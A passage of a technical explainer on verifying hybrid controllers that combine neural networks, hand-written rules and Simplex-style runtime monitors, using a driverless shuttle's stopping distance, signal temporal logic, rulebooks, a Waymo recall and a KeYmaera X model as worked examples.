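# Verifying controllers that combine neural networks, rules and runtime monitors

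## What a hybrid controller is and what verifying it means

A hybrid controller is a control system that combines a learned component, usually a neural network, with hand-written rules and a monitor that can override the network. Engineers use hybrid controllers in machines that operate in surroundings too varied for hand-written control alone and that can hurt people when they fail, such as driverless cars, drones and inspection robots. Verifying a hybrid controller means producing evidence that the whole system meets its specification, a requirement written precisely enough for a computer to check. Some of that evidence comes from running the system and some from mathematics, and the two kinds are not easy to combine.

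The word "hybrid" also has an older, separate meaning in control theory, where a hybrid system is a mathematical model that mixes discrete steps, such as a computer's decision to brake, with continuous motion. Researchers often use these models to analyse controllers that combine neural networks and rules.

### One control cycle

For example, suppose a driverless shuttle is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle in its lane. Its learned planner may accelerate at up to 2 m/s². A monitor checks the situation every 0.1 seconds. Once the monitor orders braking, the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond and then deliver a guaranteed deceleration of at least 6 m/s². The shuttle must never touch the obstacle.

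Each cycle begins with raw readings from cameras, wheel sensors and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). Perception software turns these into estimates of where the obstacle is and how fast the shuttle is moving. The learned controller, a network or stack of networks, uses the estimates to propose an action, such as accelerating at 1 m/s². The rule layer then applies hand-written constraints and priorities to that proposal. A speed limit may cap the acceleration, and a rule about giving way to ambulances outranks one about keeping to the timetable.

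The runtime monitor then checks whether the shuttle will still be in the recoverable set if the proposed action runs until the next check. The recoverable set contains the states from which the backup controller, a much simpler program that in this case only brakes, can keep the shuttle in the safe set forever. The safe set contains the states that satisfy the safety requirement now. Being in the safe set is not enough, because a shuttle travelling at full speed one metre from the obstacle is still in that set but is about to crash. If the action passes the check, the monitor allows it. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over.

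Either way, a command reaches the motors and brakes, and the plant responds. Engineers use "plant" to mean the physical system under control and its dynamics, which here means the shuttle's mass, its tyres and the road. By the time the sensors take new readings and the cycle repeats, the shuttle has covered about two metres. The five numbers above determine how far from the obstacle the monitor has to intervene.

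Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture, after work by the computer scientist Lui Sha. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating safety-critical engineering work, lists flight control and spacecraft among the architecture's uses. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes Simplex as separating capability from authority. The network supplies the skilled driving but controls the vehicle only while the monitor's conditions hold.

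### Why engineers add layers, and why the layers need checking too

The direct alternative would be to prove the network itself safe. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reason for not attempting this, which is that existing methods for proving properties of neural networks need too much computation for the large networks in modern driving software. Even with unlimited computing power, a proof would need a specification, and nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, which camera images contain an obstacle. Zheng and colleagues point out that safety requirements concern objects and their positions and movements, while the network's input is pixels.

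Engineers tolerate the network's faults at run time instead of trying to eliminate them beforehand. This works because the backup controller can be less capable than the network. For example, a backup that brakes to a halt whenever the situation is uncertain would drive very badly, but engineers can analyse its behaviour with school physics.

Under certain assumptions, a verified monitor and a verified backup can keep a system safe whatever the network does. Bansal and colleagues prove this for a procedure that uses the network's proposal, or a revised version of it, only if a checker approves, and otherwise uses the backup's action. They show that the result always satisfies the safety constraints. The proof takes a few lines and depends on three assumptions. First, the checker must be sound, which means that it never approves an unsafe action. Similarly, a sound verifier never declares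 a false statement proved. Second, the system must start in a state where the backup has a safe action that leads to another such state. Third, the safety software must be operating within its stated limits.

That last assumption can fail without the monitor detecting it. The lidar-based detector in their design is guaranteed to detect an obstacle only if it is tall enough, and the required height increases with distance. An object lying flat on the road may be too short. If the detector misses it, the monitor still calculates correctly, but its calculation omits the obstacle.

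Other faults arise between components. Suppose the perception software reports distance from a lidar unit on the roof, but the monitor's engineer assumed it was measured from the front bumper. Each part passes its own tests, but the shuttle brakes too late. Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the assurance problem to such boundaries, where information can change meaning or go missing, and conclude that a model's strong benchmark scores do not establish that the integrated system behaves correctly.

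A common-cause failure can also occur, in which one condition makes two supposedly independent layers fail together. If the shuttle's planner and monitor both take their distances from the same camera, low sun in that camera makes the distances unreliable for both, and the monitor fails when it is needed. Adding identical copies of a component does not protect against a software fault, because every copy contains the fault. *GURU* reports that these shared software faults are the main common-cause concern in digital nuclear instrumentation, where the established defence is to build the redundant parts to different designs.

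### Four kinds of result

People use the word "verified" for results that support very different claims. In *Algorithms for Validation*, Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues treat failure searches, estimates of failure probability and formal methods as distinct families of technique. Passing an ordinary test is a fourth kind of result, and each of the four supports a different claim about the shuttle.

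If engineers put a foam block on a closed course and the shuttle stops five metres short of it, they can say only that it stopped in that run, for that block, on that surface. *Runtime Verification Based on Executable Models* (2013) uses L(φ) for the set of executions that a property φ allows, so checking a single run w means checking whether w ∈ L(φ). A repeat on wet asphalt is a different w, and the first result does not cover it.

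A failure search, or falsification, tries to find one behaviour that violates the specification. It usually takes place in simulation, where an algorithm varies the obstacle's position, the road friction and the sensor noise, concentrating on the conditions that bring the shuttle closest to a collision. A collision shows that the controller violates the specification, at least in simulation, but ten thousand attempts without one show only that this search, with this budget and over this range of conditions, found none. That is normally stronger evidence than ten thousand arbitrary passes because the search targeted failures, but how much stronger depends on how good the algorithm is. *Part-X*, a test-generation method, estimates the probability that undiscovered violations exist, so the engineer can keep adding tests until the confidence is high enough.

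*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding a failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. It notes that the last is what matters for acceptance and certification. A statistical estimate can support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the shuttle fails to stop in fewer than one approach in 10,000, provided that future approaches resemble the sampled ones. If the shuttle moves to a hillier town, the figure may no longer apply.

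Using such an estimate also means accepting that failures will occur. In *Software Testing and Analysis*, Pezzè and Young (2008) define correctness as consistency with the specification in all circumstances, and reliability as a statistical approximation to correctness. They add that software with a nontrivial specification is almost never correct in this full sense.

Formal verification tries to cover "all circumstances" with a mathematical proof instead of individual runs. Engineers write a model M, which contains equations for the shuttle's motion, the monitor's decision rule and a bound on what the planner may do. They then prove that the specification φ allows every execution of the model, written L(M) ⊆ L(φ) in the notation above. The proof covers infinitely many cases, including every starting distance in the recoverable set and every sequence of accelerations up to 2 m/s². The only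 fact it uses about the planner is the acceleration limit, so it needs no information about the inside of the network. It establishes that the shuttle never hits the obstacle in the model, but doesn't by itself establish this for the real shuttle.

### Samples of the real system, every case of a model

The central gap in verifying hybrid controllers is that no method covers every case of the real system. Road and track tests run the real system in only some cases, and proofs that cover every case apply to a model of it.

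*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) states that a safety proof carries over to the physical machine only to the extent that the model is adequate. Showing that the model matches reality is a separate task from showing that the controller works in the model. In a model of a bouncing ball, for example, setting the damping coefficient to 1 makes the ball return to its full height on every bounce. One can prove things about that ball rigorously, but real balls lose height. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016), which contains safety proofs for models of robots similar to the shuttle, acknowledges that any model deviates from the real robot to some extent.

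The weak point in the shuttle's proof is the assumption that the brakes can always deliver 6 m/s². That figure is cautious on dry asphalt, but the tyres cannot achieve it on ice, so the shuttle can hit the obstacle even if the proof contains no errors. The standard response is to state an operating domain, the conditions of road, weather and speed in which the makers intend the system to work, and to exclude ice from it. This is reasonable, but the makers must then show that the shuttle stays inside its domain and that the brakes achieve 6 m/s² everywhere within it. Both require measurements on real vehicles, so the proof depends on tests.

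Simulation, like testing, covers only a sample of possible runs, and like formal proof, it examines a model rather than the real system. But it lets engineers run a great many dangerous situations cheaply and without hurting anyone. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes a project on a robotic arm for capturing space debris in which requirements that appeared to be met in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware. The same report lists as an open question how to combine the results of different techniques into an overall level of confidence.

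### Two architectures in service

Two American robotaxi companies published accounts of their layered designs in August 2026. Both are the companies' own descriptions.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a validation layer on board each car, separate from the models that plan the driving. It checks every trajectory the planner proposes against physical constraints and traffic laws, and blocks any that break a limit or risk a collision. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, gave the company's reason for this design in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. He said that pure end-to-end networks, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, could not meet Waymo's safety bar at the scale it operates. Axios also observed that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with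 Waymo's head start.

Waymo calls the validation layer "AI-based" and says it draws on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and on reasoning inspired by generative AI. In Simplex, by contrast, the part that decides is supposed to be simple enough to verify. A learned checker may well catch more bad trajectories than a simple one. But proving that it catches all of them is hard for the same reasons as proving the planner safe, and fixed limits do not help if the checker misjudges whether a trajectory stays within them.

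The onboard layer's independence is also hard to judge from outside. Waymo's earlier post, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, explains that the foundation model behind the driving software generates trajectories and produces signals for validating them. Neither post specifies how much the onboard layer relies on those signals. If it relies on them, one mistaken estimate could reach both the planner and its checker.

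Zoox runs robotaxis without steering wheels or pedals. Its text, reprinted in CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework*, describes an extra collision-checking layer that uses its own perception and algorithms to check the main system's planned trajectory, and can intervene if the trajectory is unsafe. As described, this design more directly addresses the risk that the planner and checker rely on the same wrong picture of the road. But separate perception software can still depend on the same sensors, and the text does not specify which sensors the checker uses.

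Zoox supports its design with several of the kinds of evidence described above. Its simulations use optimisation to search for the conditions in which a collision is most likely. To estimate risk, its analysts weight the results by how often the fleet meets those conditions. Its engineers also stage difficult scenes on closed courses. The results all go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) points out that the company does not publish the risk figure its fleet achieves, and Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) cautions that the framework reflects Zoox's own methods and assumptions and has not been independently certified. Waymo cites simulation and its 200 million driverless miles. Neither company's account includes a proof, even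 about a model, that its checker will intervene in time.

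## Stating the requirements and checking the rules

Tests and proofs both compare a system's behaviour with a specification, so a mistake in the specification affects both. A hybrid controller's specification consists of safety requirements for the whole machine and the rules that the rule layer applies to the network's proposals. Engineers derive the requirements from an analysis of what could go wrong and write them as formulas. They then use software to look for contradictions and gaps in the rules.

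### From a hazard to a requirement

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a widely used method for the first step. Older methods mostly identify parts that might fail, while STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as designed but the parts interact badly.

Leveson and Thomas (2018) begin the analysis in *STPA Handbook* with the losses to prevent, such as an injury. They then list hazards, which are states of the whole system that could lead to those losses. For the shuttle, one hazard is coming within 2 metres of an obstacle. "Brake failure" isn't a hazard in this sense, because it describes a component, and a shuttle with perfect brakes can still get too close. Inverting the hazard gives the constraint that the shuttle must stay at least 2 metres from any obstacle. This is stricter than forbidding contact, so it leaves some room for errors in the measured distance.

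The analysts then draw a diagram of which component commands which, and what feedback each receives. For every command they ask about four ways it could be unsafe. Applied to the monitor's braking order, these are:

- The monitor does not order braking although an obstacle is close.
- It orders hard braking on a clear road with a lorry close behind.
- It orders braking half a second late, which uses up 10 metres at 20 m/s.
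- It releases the brakes before the shuttle has stopped.

Finally, they work out how each of these could happen and write requirements to prevent it. Late braking could come from the mix-up over whether distances are measured from the roof or the front bumper, so one requirement would specify which to use. The method's steps fit engineered components more easily than a trained network, so *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts the method to controllers that learn by trial and reward.

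Thomas (2013), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, automated part of generating requirements. Engineers list the variables that matter and their possible values, and a program generates every combination for them to judge. The combinations include only the listed variables, so if nobody lists "lane closed", none of them will cover a construction zone.

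Each requirement also needs to state its operating domain. Specifications often use what *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* calls the assumption/guarantee style, in which the system will behave in a certain way if certain conditions hold. For the shuttle, the assumptions include a speed of at most 20 m/s and a road on which the brakes provide a deceleration of 6 m/s².

### Writing the requirement as a formula

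"Stay at least 2 metres away" is still too loose for a computer, which needs to know which distance counts and for how long. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for precise statements about measured quantities that change over time. In STL, the requirement for a one-minute approach is:

G[0,60] (gap ≥ 2)

Here "gap" is the distance in metres from the front bumper to the obstacle, G means "always", and the brackets give the period in seconds. *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds the language from comparisons such as gap ≥ 2 and the words "not", "and" and "until". "Eventually", written F, is a special case of "until", and a condition "always" holds if its opposite does not "eventually" hold. Engineers need both "always" and "eventually", because a shuttle that never leaves the depot satisfies the gap requirement. A second formula, F[0,600] (at next stop), requires the shuttle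 to reach the next stop within ten minutes.

It helps to know by how much a run satisfies or violates a formula. In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, Fainekos and Pappas proposed replacing the yes-or-no answer with a graded one for a closely related logic. For the shuttle's formula, the robustness value is the smallest value of gap − 2 during the run. If the smallest gap is 3.1 metres, the run satisfies the requirement with a margin of 1.1 metres. If it is 1.4 metres, the value is −0.6, and the minus sign marks a violation. When "and" joins two requirements, the combined value is the smaller of the two. Test tools can use these values to guide a search towards failures.

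Margins can be measured in time as well as distance, as in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010). For example, a shuttle that must begin braking within 0.5 seconds and does so after 0.3 seconds has a margin of 0.2 seconds.

A margin can also account for what happens between measurements. Suppose the shuttle swerves past an obstacle while its computer records the gap every 0.1 seconds. At 20 m/s, the gap could shrink by up to 1 metre and grow back between two readings. If the smallest reading is 3.1 metres, the true gap never fell below 2.1 metres, so the requirement holds. If the smallest reading is 2.5 metres, the gap may have fallen to 1.5 metres, and the readings alone can't establish whether the requirement holds.

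When a formula mixes units, its robustness value can depend on which units are chosen. Suppose a run meets the gap requirement by 1.1 metres and a speed limit by 0.4 m/s. The combined value is the smaller margin, 0.4, which comes from the speed limit. If the engineer switches to km/h, the speed margin becomes 1.44 and the combined value becomes 1.1, which comes from the gap. The run passes either way, but the change of units changes which requirement appears closest to being violated.

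### Checking the rules against each other

Rules that make sense separately can still conflict. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) lists 25 rules for judging a driving controller. That makes 300 pairs and over 33 million combinations, too many to check by reading.

Engineers use two kinds of tool to check the rules. A constraint solver takes a list of conditions and tries either to find values that meet them all or to prove that none exist. A model checker explores the sequences of steps that a model allows. Both can help determine whether the rules forbid every action in some state, whether two rules demand incompatible actions, and whether the priority order selects the action its authors intended.

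Suppose the shuttle is in the right-hand lane of a two-lane road, with a barrier on its right, and has two rules:

- **Closed-lane rule:** stay out of closed lanes.
- **Hazard rule:** keep at least 2 metres from any hazard ahead.

The shuttle can keep going, brake in its lane, or move left. Braking from speed v takes 0.2v metres while the brakes respond, and then v²/12 metres at 6 m/s². So braking satisfies the hazard rule only if the gap is at least 0.2v + v²/12 + 2, which is 39.3 metres at 20 m/s. An engineer asks the solver for a state in which every action breaks a rule, and it returns:

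speed = 20 m/s, gap = 30 m, left lane = closed

| Action | Closed-lane rule | Hazard rule |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going | Satisfied | Violated |
| Brake in lane | Satisfied | Violated: impact at 9.4 m/s |
| Move left | Violated | Satisfied, if the shuttle can steer clear in time |

The shuttle may never get into this state. If it detects the hazard from far away, the monitor will order braking well before the gap shrinks to 30 metres. But a load falling off a lorry 30 metres ahead would put the shuttle in this state. A model checker can check whether the state is reachable, but the result depends on whether the engineer's model includes falling loads.

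Thomas gives a general test for such conflicts. The requirements must forbid a command in any context where giving it causes a hazard, and require it in any context where withholding it causes one. If both apply in the same context, no set of requirements can work. Engineers can sometimes rank the two hazards and accept the lesser one, but Thomas considers it generally better to redesign the system so that neither occurs. For example, if the shuttle slows to 17 m/s beside closed lanes, it needs only 29.5 metres to stop, including a 2-metre margin, and the conflict at 30 metres disappears. This works only if hazards never first appear closer than 30 metres, so the operating domain must include that assumption.

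Software can also find faults other than contradictions. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for checking rules that lawyers, ethicists and engineers wrote for machines such as care robots and drones. One rule requires a dressing robot to start within ten minutes of a request unless the curtains are open. The tool looks for conflicts, redundant rules, rule sets that fail to prevent what worried their authors, and rule sets so strict that the machine cannot do its job. Checking 233 rules across nine case studies revealed 62 problems. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends fixing conflicts first, because the later checks leave out the conflicting situations and can give misleading results.

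### Ranking the rules

When no action satisfies every rule, designers need to have specified which rule the controller should break. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) and used it at the self-driving company nuTonomy. In a rulebook, each rule scores every possible run by how badly the run violates it. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds spent above the limit, so that a car that has to speed does so only briefly.

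The rulebook then ranks the rules. Run x is at least as good as run y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. If the ranking is complete, the controller compares runs on the top rule first and moves down the list only to break ties. In the shuttle's dead end, the controller takes the closed lane if the hazard rule is on top, and brakes, with a 9.4 m/s impact, if the closed-lane rule is. The better choice depends on facts that neither rule covers, such as whether the hazard is a cardboard box or a person, and whether people are working behind the cones. A better rulebook would have separate rules for these cases.

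A rulebook can also leave some rules unranked. Censi and colleagues give the example of an obstacle that a car can either pass closely within its lane or avoid widely by crossing the line. A national rulebook could leave that choice open, and a local one could settle it. They prove that adding a priority between unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank, or adding a new rule at the bottom never reverses a preference the rulebook already contains. Adding a rule higher up can reverse existing preferences.

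A single fixed order of priority may not suit every situation. In *ScenicRules* (2026), an ambulance on duty may put progress above some road rules, and an algorithm adjusts the order to match human judgements of example drives. *Towards a Digital Highway Code* (2022), which uses a model checker to find conflicts between traffic rules, also concludes that priorities have to depend on the situation.

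Another weakness of strict ranking is that a tiny gain on a high-ranked rule outweighs any loss on a lower one. Suppose the hazard rule requires 3 metres of clearance and a broken-down car leaves only 2.9. If the hazard rule ranks highest, the shuttle will move into a closed lane to gain the missing 0.1 metres. Engineers can prevent this by giving the hazard rule a threshold that reflects real danger and ranking mere preferences lower.

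### The construction-zone recall

Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis in June 2026 because they could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), submitted to the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, Waymo attributes this to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

A wrong priority and a perception failure need different fixes. Engineers can correct a wrong priority by reordering the rules. But if the perception software never reports the lane as closed, the closed-lane rule never applies, whatever its priority. The filing describes the Phoenix incidents in April, one on the 11th and five on the 19th, as failures to recognise ramp closure signs. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. For those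 incidents, the filing gives both wrong priority and perception failure as explanations, joined by "and/or".

A solver could have found the conflict between closed lanes and other hazards, but it could not have determined which should take priority, because both orders are logically consistent. A person has to judge the result. The filing also does not specify whether the priority was a written rule or learned by a network. If a network had learned it, there may have been no rule to check.

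Waymo's remedy improves recognition of construction zones, ranks them more appropriately against other freeway hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. Slowing down is closer to the redesign Thomas prefers, and it helps even when the car is unsure what it is seeing. While Waymo worked on the problem, it restricted freeway driving, which in effect narrowed the operating domain. It began to resume freeway service on June 25.

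### Meeting the wrong specification

A system can meet its specification and still cause an accident. Leveson and Thomas describe an airliner whose software blocked the thrust reversers, which slow a plane after landing, unless it detected that the plane was on the ground. The checks included the weight on the wheels and how fast they were spinning. On a very wet runway, the wheels skimmed over the water, the software kept the reversers blocked, and the plane ran off the end. The software worked as specified, but its designers had wrongly treated "the wheels are loaded and spinning" as equivalent to "the plane has landed".

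The Mars Polar Lander's software was missing a requirement. The software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected with sensors in the legs. Unfolding the legs also made these sensors give false signals. Engineers expected this, but nobody had put it in the software requirements, so the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

A controller can also satisfy a rule because nothing could ever violate it. Two of the 25 driving rules mentioned above, on turn signals and lane selection, are placeholders that the paper labels "never violated", so a perfect score on them is not evidence of good driving.

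### Finding out whether the specification is right

People are bad at checking formulas by reading them, so a reviewer's approval is weak evidence that a specification is correct. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether STL specifications for a capture-the-flag game would always lead to a win. Participants could answer that a specification was valid, that no plan could meet it, or that it allowed a loss. They were right 45% of the time on average. Half the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to approve specifications, including bad ones. Those who knew formal methods did somewhat better but were often overconfident, and translating the symbols into English made no significant difference. The game was artificial and the training short, so engineers reviewing their own system may do better.

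People often find a concrete case easier to judge than a formula. Suppose an engineer takes "gap" to mean the distance to the nearest object and asks a solver for a run that violates G(gap ≥ 2). The solver might return a parked shuttle with a passenger standing at the door. This should be allowed, so the engineer changes the formula to G(speed > 0 → gap ≥ 2), which requires a gap of at least 2 metres whenever the shuttle is moving. Asking for runs that satisfy the formula is also useful because they reveal missing requirements. For example, a shuttle that never leaves the depot satisfies this formula.

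Specification mining derives candidate requirements from documents or recorded behaviour. If the shuttle has never come within 1.2 metres of anything, a mining tool may produce the requirement G(gap ≥ 1.2). But that describes what the shuttle has done, which may be unsafe. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend treating mined specifications as hypotheses, and recording where each came from and what checks it has passed.

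They recommend the same caution with drafts by language models, which can turn English into formulas quickly but make mistakes that are hard to spot. The system in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) produced valid syntax every time but the right meaning in only 88.4% of cases, so a computer would accept all of its formulas even though roughly one in nine was wrong. Many mistakes involve numbers. In an example from Ye and colleagues, a requirement gives values of 10,000 feet, 200 knots and half an hour, which must be converted to 3,048 metres, 102.89 m/s and 1,800 seconds. Their system leaves such conversions to ordinary software and uses the language model for the wording and structure.

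Conversion software can't check whether the model interpreted the requirement correctly. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) has models explain which part of the English each part of the formula represents, and discusses drawing formulas as timelines for people who don't read logic. These may help reviewers, but an explanation from the same model can repeat its mistake. Zheng and colleagues call for independent checks that the formula is well formed, that some behaviour can satisfy it, that it traces back to a stated requirement, and that it agrees with the system's observed behaviour. If the formula disagrees with observed behaviour, either the formula or the system could be wrong, and an engineer has to work out which.

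## Proving that the override keeps the system safe

Once engineers have a specification, they can try to prove that the monitor and backup controller enforce it no matter what the learned planner does. The hard part is showing that the proof's assumptions hold on a real vehicle.

### Using simplicity to control complexity

Simplex began as a way to replace control software while a machine was running. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, demonstrated it on equipment that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing. New software may contain faults, so Simplex keeps a reliable controller ready to take over. A neural network raises the same problem as an untested upgrade, because it may perform better than the old controller but nobody can rule out serious mistakes.

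Sha set out the general principle in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes it as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Sha illustrates this with sorting in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose a programmer has proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot verify a faster one. The system runs the fast program first and allows it only to rearrange the items, not to add, delete or change any. It then checks that the output is in order, which takes one pass through the list. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list, so the list always comes out sorted even if the fast program never works.

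A vehicle often can't check a command this way, because there may be no test for whether a steering command is "correct". But it can check whether the backup could still keep the vehicle safe after the command takes effect. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a complex flight controller optimised for that aircraft and a simpler one based on the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The complex controller is supposed to keep the plane within the conditions the simpler one can handle.

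### The theorem

Let R be the recoverable set and T the longest time between two checks. A permitted action is any command within the stated limits of the actuators, such as accelerating at up to 2 m/s². The theorem has three conditions:

1. The system starts in R.
2. If the backup controller takes over in R, it keeps the system in R for as long as it is in control.
3. At each check, the monitor leaves the learned controller in charge only if every permitted action would keep the system in R until the next check, at most T later. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

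If all three hold, the system never leaves R. Every state in R is in the safe set, so the system always meets its safety requirement.

The proof is by induction on the checks. By condition 1, the system starts in R. Suppose it is in R at some check. If the monitor leaves the learned controller in charge, condition 3 guarantees that the system stays in R up to and including the next check. If the backup takes over, condition 2 guarantees the same. The system therefore stays in R forever.

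The proof's only assumption about the network is that its commands stay within the actuators' limits. Engineers can therefore retrain the network or replace it with a larger one without redoing the proof, as long as those limits stay the same.

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) proves a version of this theorem for robot software and applies it to a surveillance drone. In tests, the standard flight controller usually followed its route well, but at high speed it overshot and hit obstacles. The SOTER monitor looks two cycles ahead instead of one because the backup runs on its own schedule and may need up to one more cycle before it first acts.

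Condition 2 is often the hardest to establish because it covers unlimited time. It is easy to establish for the shuttle, which stays safe once it has stopped in front of a stationary obstacle. Stopping would not be enough if the obstacle were a lorry reversing towards it. Fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight, so Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues suggest a backup that flies a group of them in non-intersecting circles until a human can step in (*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*).

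For more complicated backups, engineers can compute the reachable set one short period at a time, using simple shapes that are slightly too large so that they miss no reachable state. If the shapes for a new period all lie inside the ones already computed, the system cannot reach anything new, and the result holds for all time. But the excess adds up from one period to the next, so this may never happen. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, report that many papers on Simplex assume a verified backup and correct switching. They point out that the whole guarantee is lost if the backup isn't verified, and that cautious approximations make the computed recoverable set too small, so the monitor intervenes when it doesn't need to.

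The theorem covers only safety, so a monitor that triggered braking at every check would satisfy it. Sheikhi and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem that gives conditions under which their variant's monitor never overrides a well-behaved controller.

### The shuttle's stopping distance

To apply the theorem, engineers need to calculate R for the shuttle. The calculation here uses the basic requirement that the shuttle never touches the obstacle. If the shuttle must stay at least 2 metres away, each distance at which the monitor must act increases by 2 metres.

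Suppose the monitor orders braking when the shuttle's speed is v. In the worst case, the planner's last command keeps accelerating the shuttle at 2 m/s² for the 0.2 seconds that the brakes take to respond, so it travels 0.2v + 0.04 metres and reaches a speed of v + 0.4. Stopping from that speed at 6 m/s² takes another (v + 0.4)²/12 metres. The shuttle is therefore in R if:

gap > 0.2v + 0.04 + (v + 0.4)²/12

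At 20 m/s, the right-hand side is 4 + 0.04 + 34.68, or about 38.7 metres. The stopping distance used earlier to find conflicts between rules, without its 2-metre margin, was 1.4 metres shorter because it assumed a constant speed while the brakes respond.

The monitor has to act before the gap shrinks to 38.7 metres, because it won't check again for 0.1 seconds. The worst permitted action in that time is full acceleration, which would carry the shuttle 2.01 metres and raise its speed to 20.2 m/s. At that speed, the formula gives 39.44 metres. So at 20 m/s, the monitor can leave the planner in charge only if the gap is at least 2.01 + 39.44 = 41.45 metres, which engineers would round up to 41.5. Rounding down to 41.4 would allow a collision at 0.8 m/s.

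The worst case for a shuttle that just passes this check is as follows:

| Time | Event | Gap | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The shuttle passes the check and accelerates | 41.50 m | 20.0 m/s |
| 0.1 s | It fails the next check, and the monitor orders braking | 39.49 m | 20.2 m/s |
| 0.3 s | The brakes respond | 35.41 m | 20.6 m/s |
| 3.7 s | The shuttle stops | 0.05 m | 0 m/s |

At the second check, the shuttle is 39.49 metres from the obstacle and needs 39.44 to stop, so it is still in R, as condition 3 requires. It stops 5 centimetres from the obstacle. If the planner had held a steady 20 m/s instead of accelerating, the shuttle would have stopped 2.2 metres from it. The monitor has to allow for the worst case because it has no information about what the planner will do.

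### The same override on a wet road

Suppose rain reduces the braking to 4 m/s², but the monitor still calculates with 6 m/s². The run is the same until the brakes respond, when the shuttle is 35.41 metres from the obstacle and moving at 20.6 m/s. Stopping from that speed now takes 20.6²/8 = 53.0 metres, so the shuttle hits the obstacle at √(20.6² − 2 × 4 × 35.41), or about 11.9 m/s (43 km/h). The correct threshold for this road would have been 59.1 metres.

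The proof is valid, but condition 2 is false on this road. Engineers calculated R assuming better brakes, so the backup can't keep the shuttle in R. Similarly, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that physical failures can change a system's dynamics so that the original Simplex design no longer works.

Smaller errors in the assumptions can also cause a collision. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the monitor's threshold at 41.5 metres:

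| Change | Threshold needed at 20 m/s | Worst case with a 41.5 m threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5 m | Stops 5 cm away |
| The planner can accelerate at 2.5 m/s² | 42.0 m | Collision at 2.4 m/s |
| The monitor misses one check | 44.2 m | Collision at 5.7 m/s |
| The brakes provide only 4 m/s² | 59.1 m | Collision at 11.9 m/s |

Engineers could use 59.1 metres in all weather, but then the monitor would intervene almost 18 metres too early on dry roads. They could also use a different threshold or a lower speed limit when it rains, but both options depend on the shuttle reliably detecting a wet road, which is a new assumption that needs its own evidence.

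### Checking the proof by computer

The shuttle's proof is short enough to check by hand. Models that include steering or several vehicles need much longer proofs, in which people easily overlook a case. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover (a program for constructing and checking proofs) for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. Researchers have used it on ground robots, railway systems and ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft.

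The user describes the system as a short program. For the shuttle, leaving out the brakes' delay to keep it simple, this could be:

```
( ( ?(gap > D(v)); a := *; ?(-6 ≤ a ≤ 2)  ∪  a := -6 );
  t := 0;
  { gap' = -v, v' = a, t' = 1  &  v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ 0.1 } )*
```

The first line contains the two options, separated by ∪. A question mark means the run continues only if the condition is true, so the planner can act only if the gap exceeds the monitor's threshold D(v). The command `a := *` sets the acceleration to any number, and the next test limits that number to what the actuators can do. These two commands represent the planner's entire neural network. The other option is the backup, which brakes at 6 m/s². The last line describes the motion between checks, which lasts at most 0.1 seconds. The gap shrinks at speed v, and the speed changes at rate a. The final star repeats everything any number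 of times.

Without the brakes' delay, the shuttle needs v²/12 metres to stop, and D(v) is 0.1v + 0.01 + (v + 0.2)²/12. The claim to prove is:

(gap > v²/12 ∧ v ≥ 0) → [program] gap > 0

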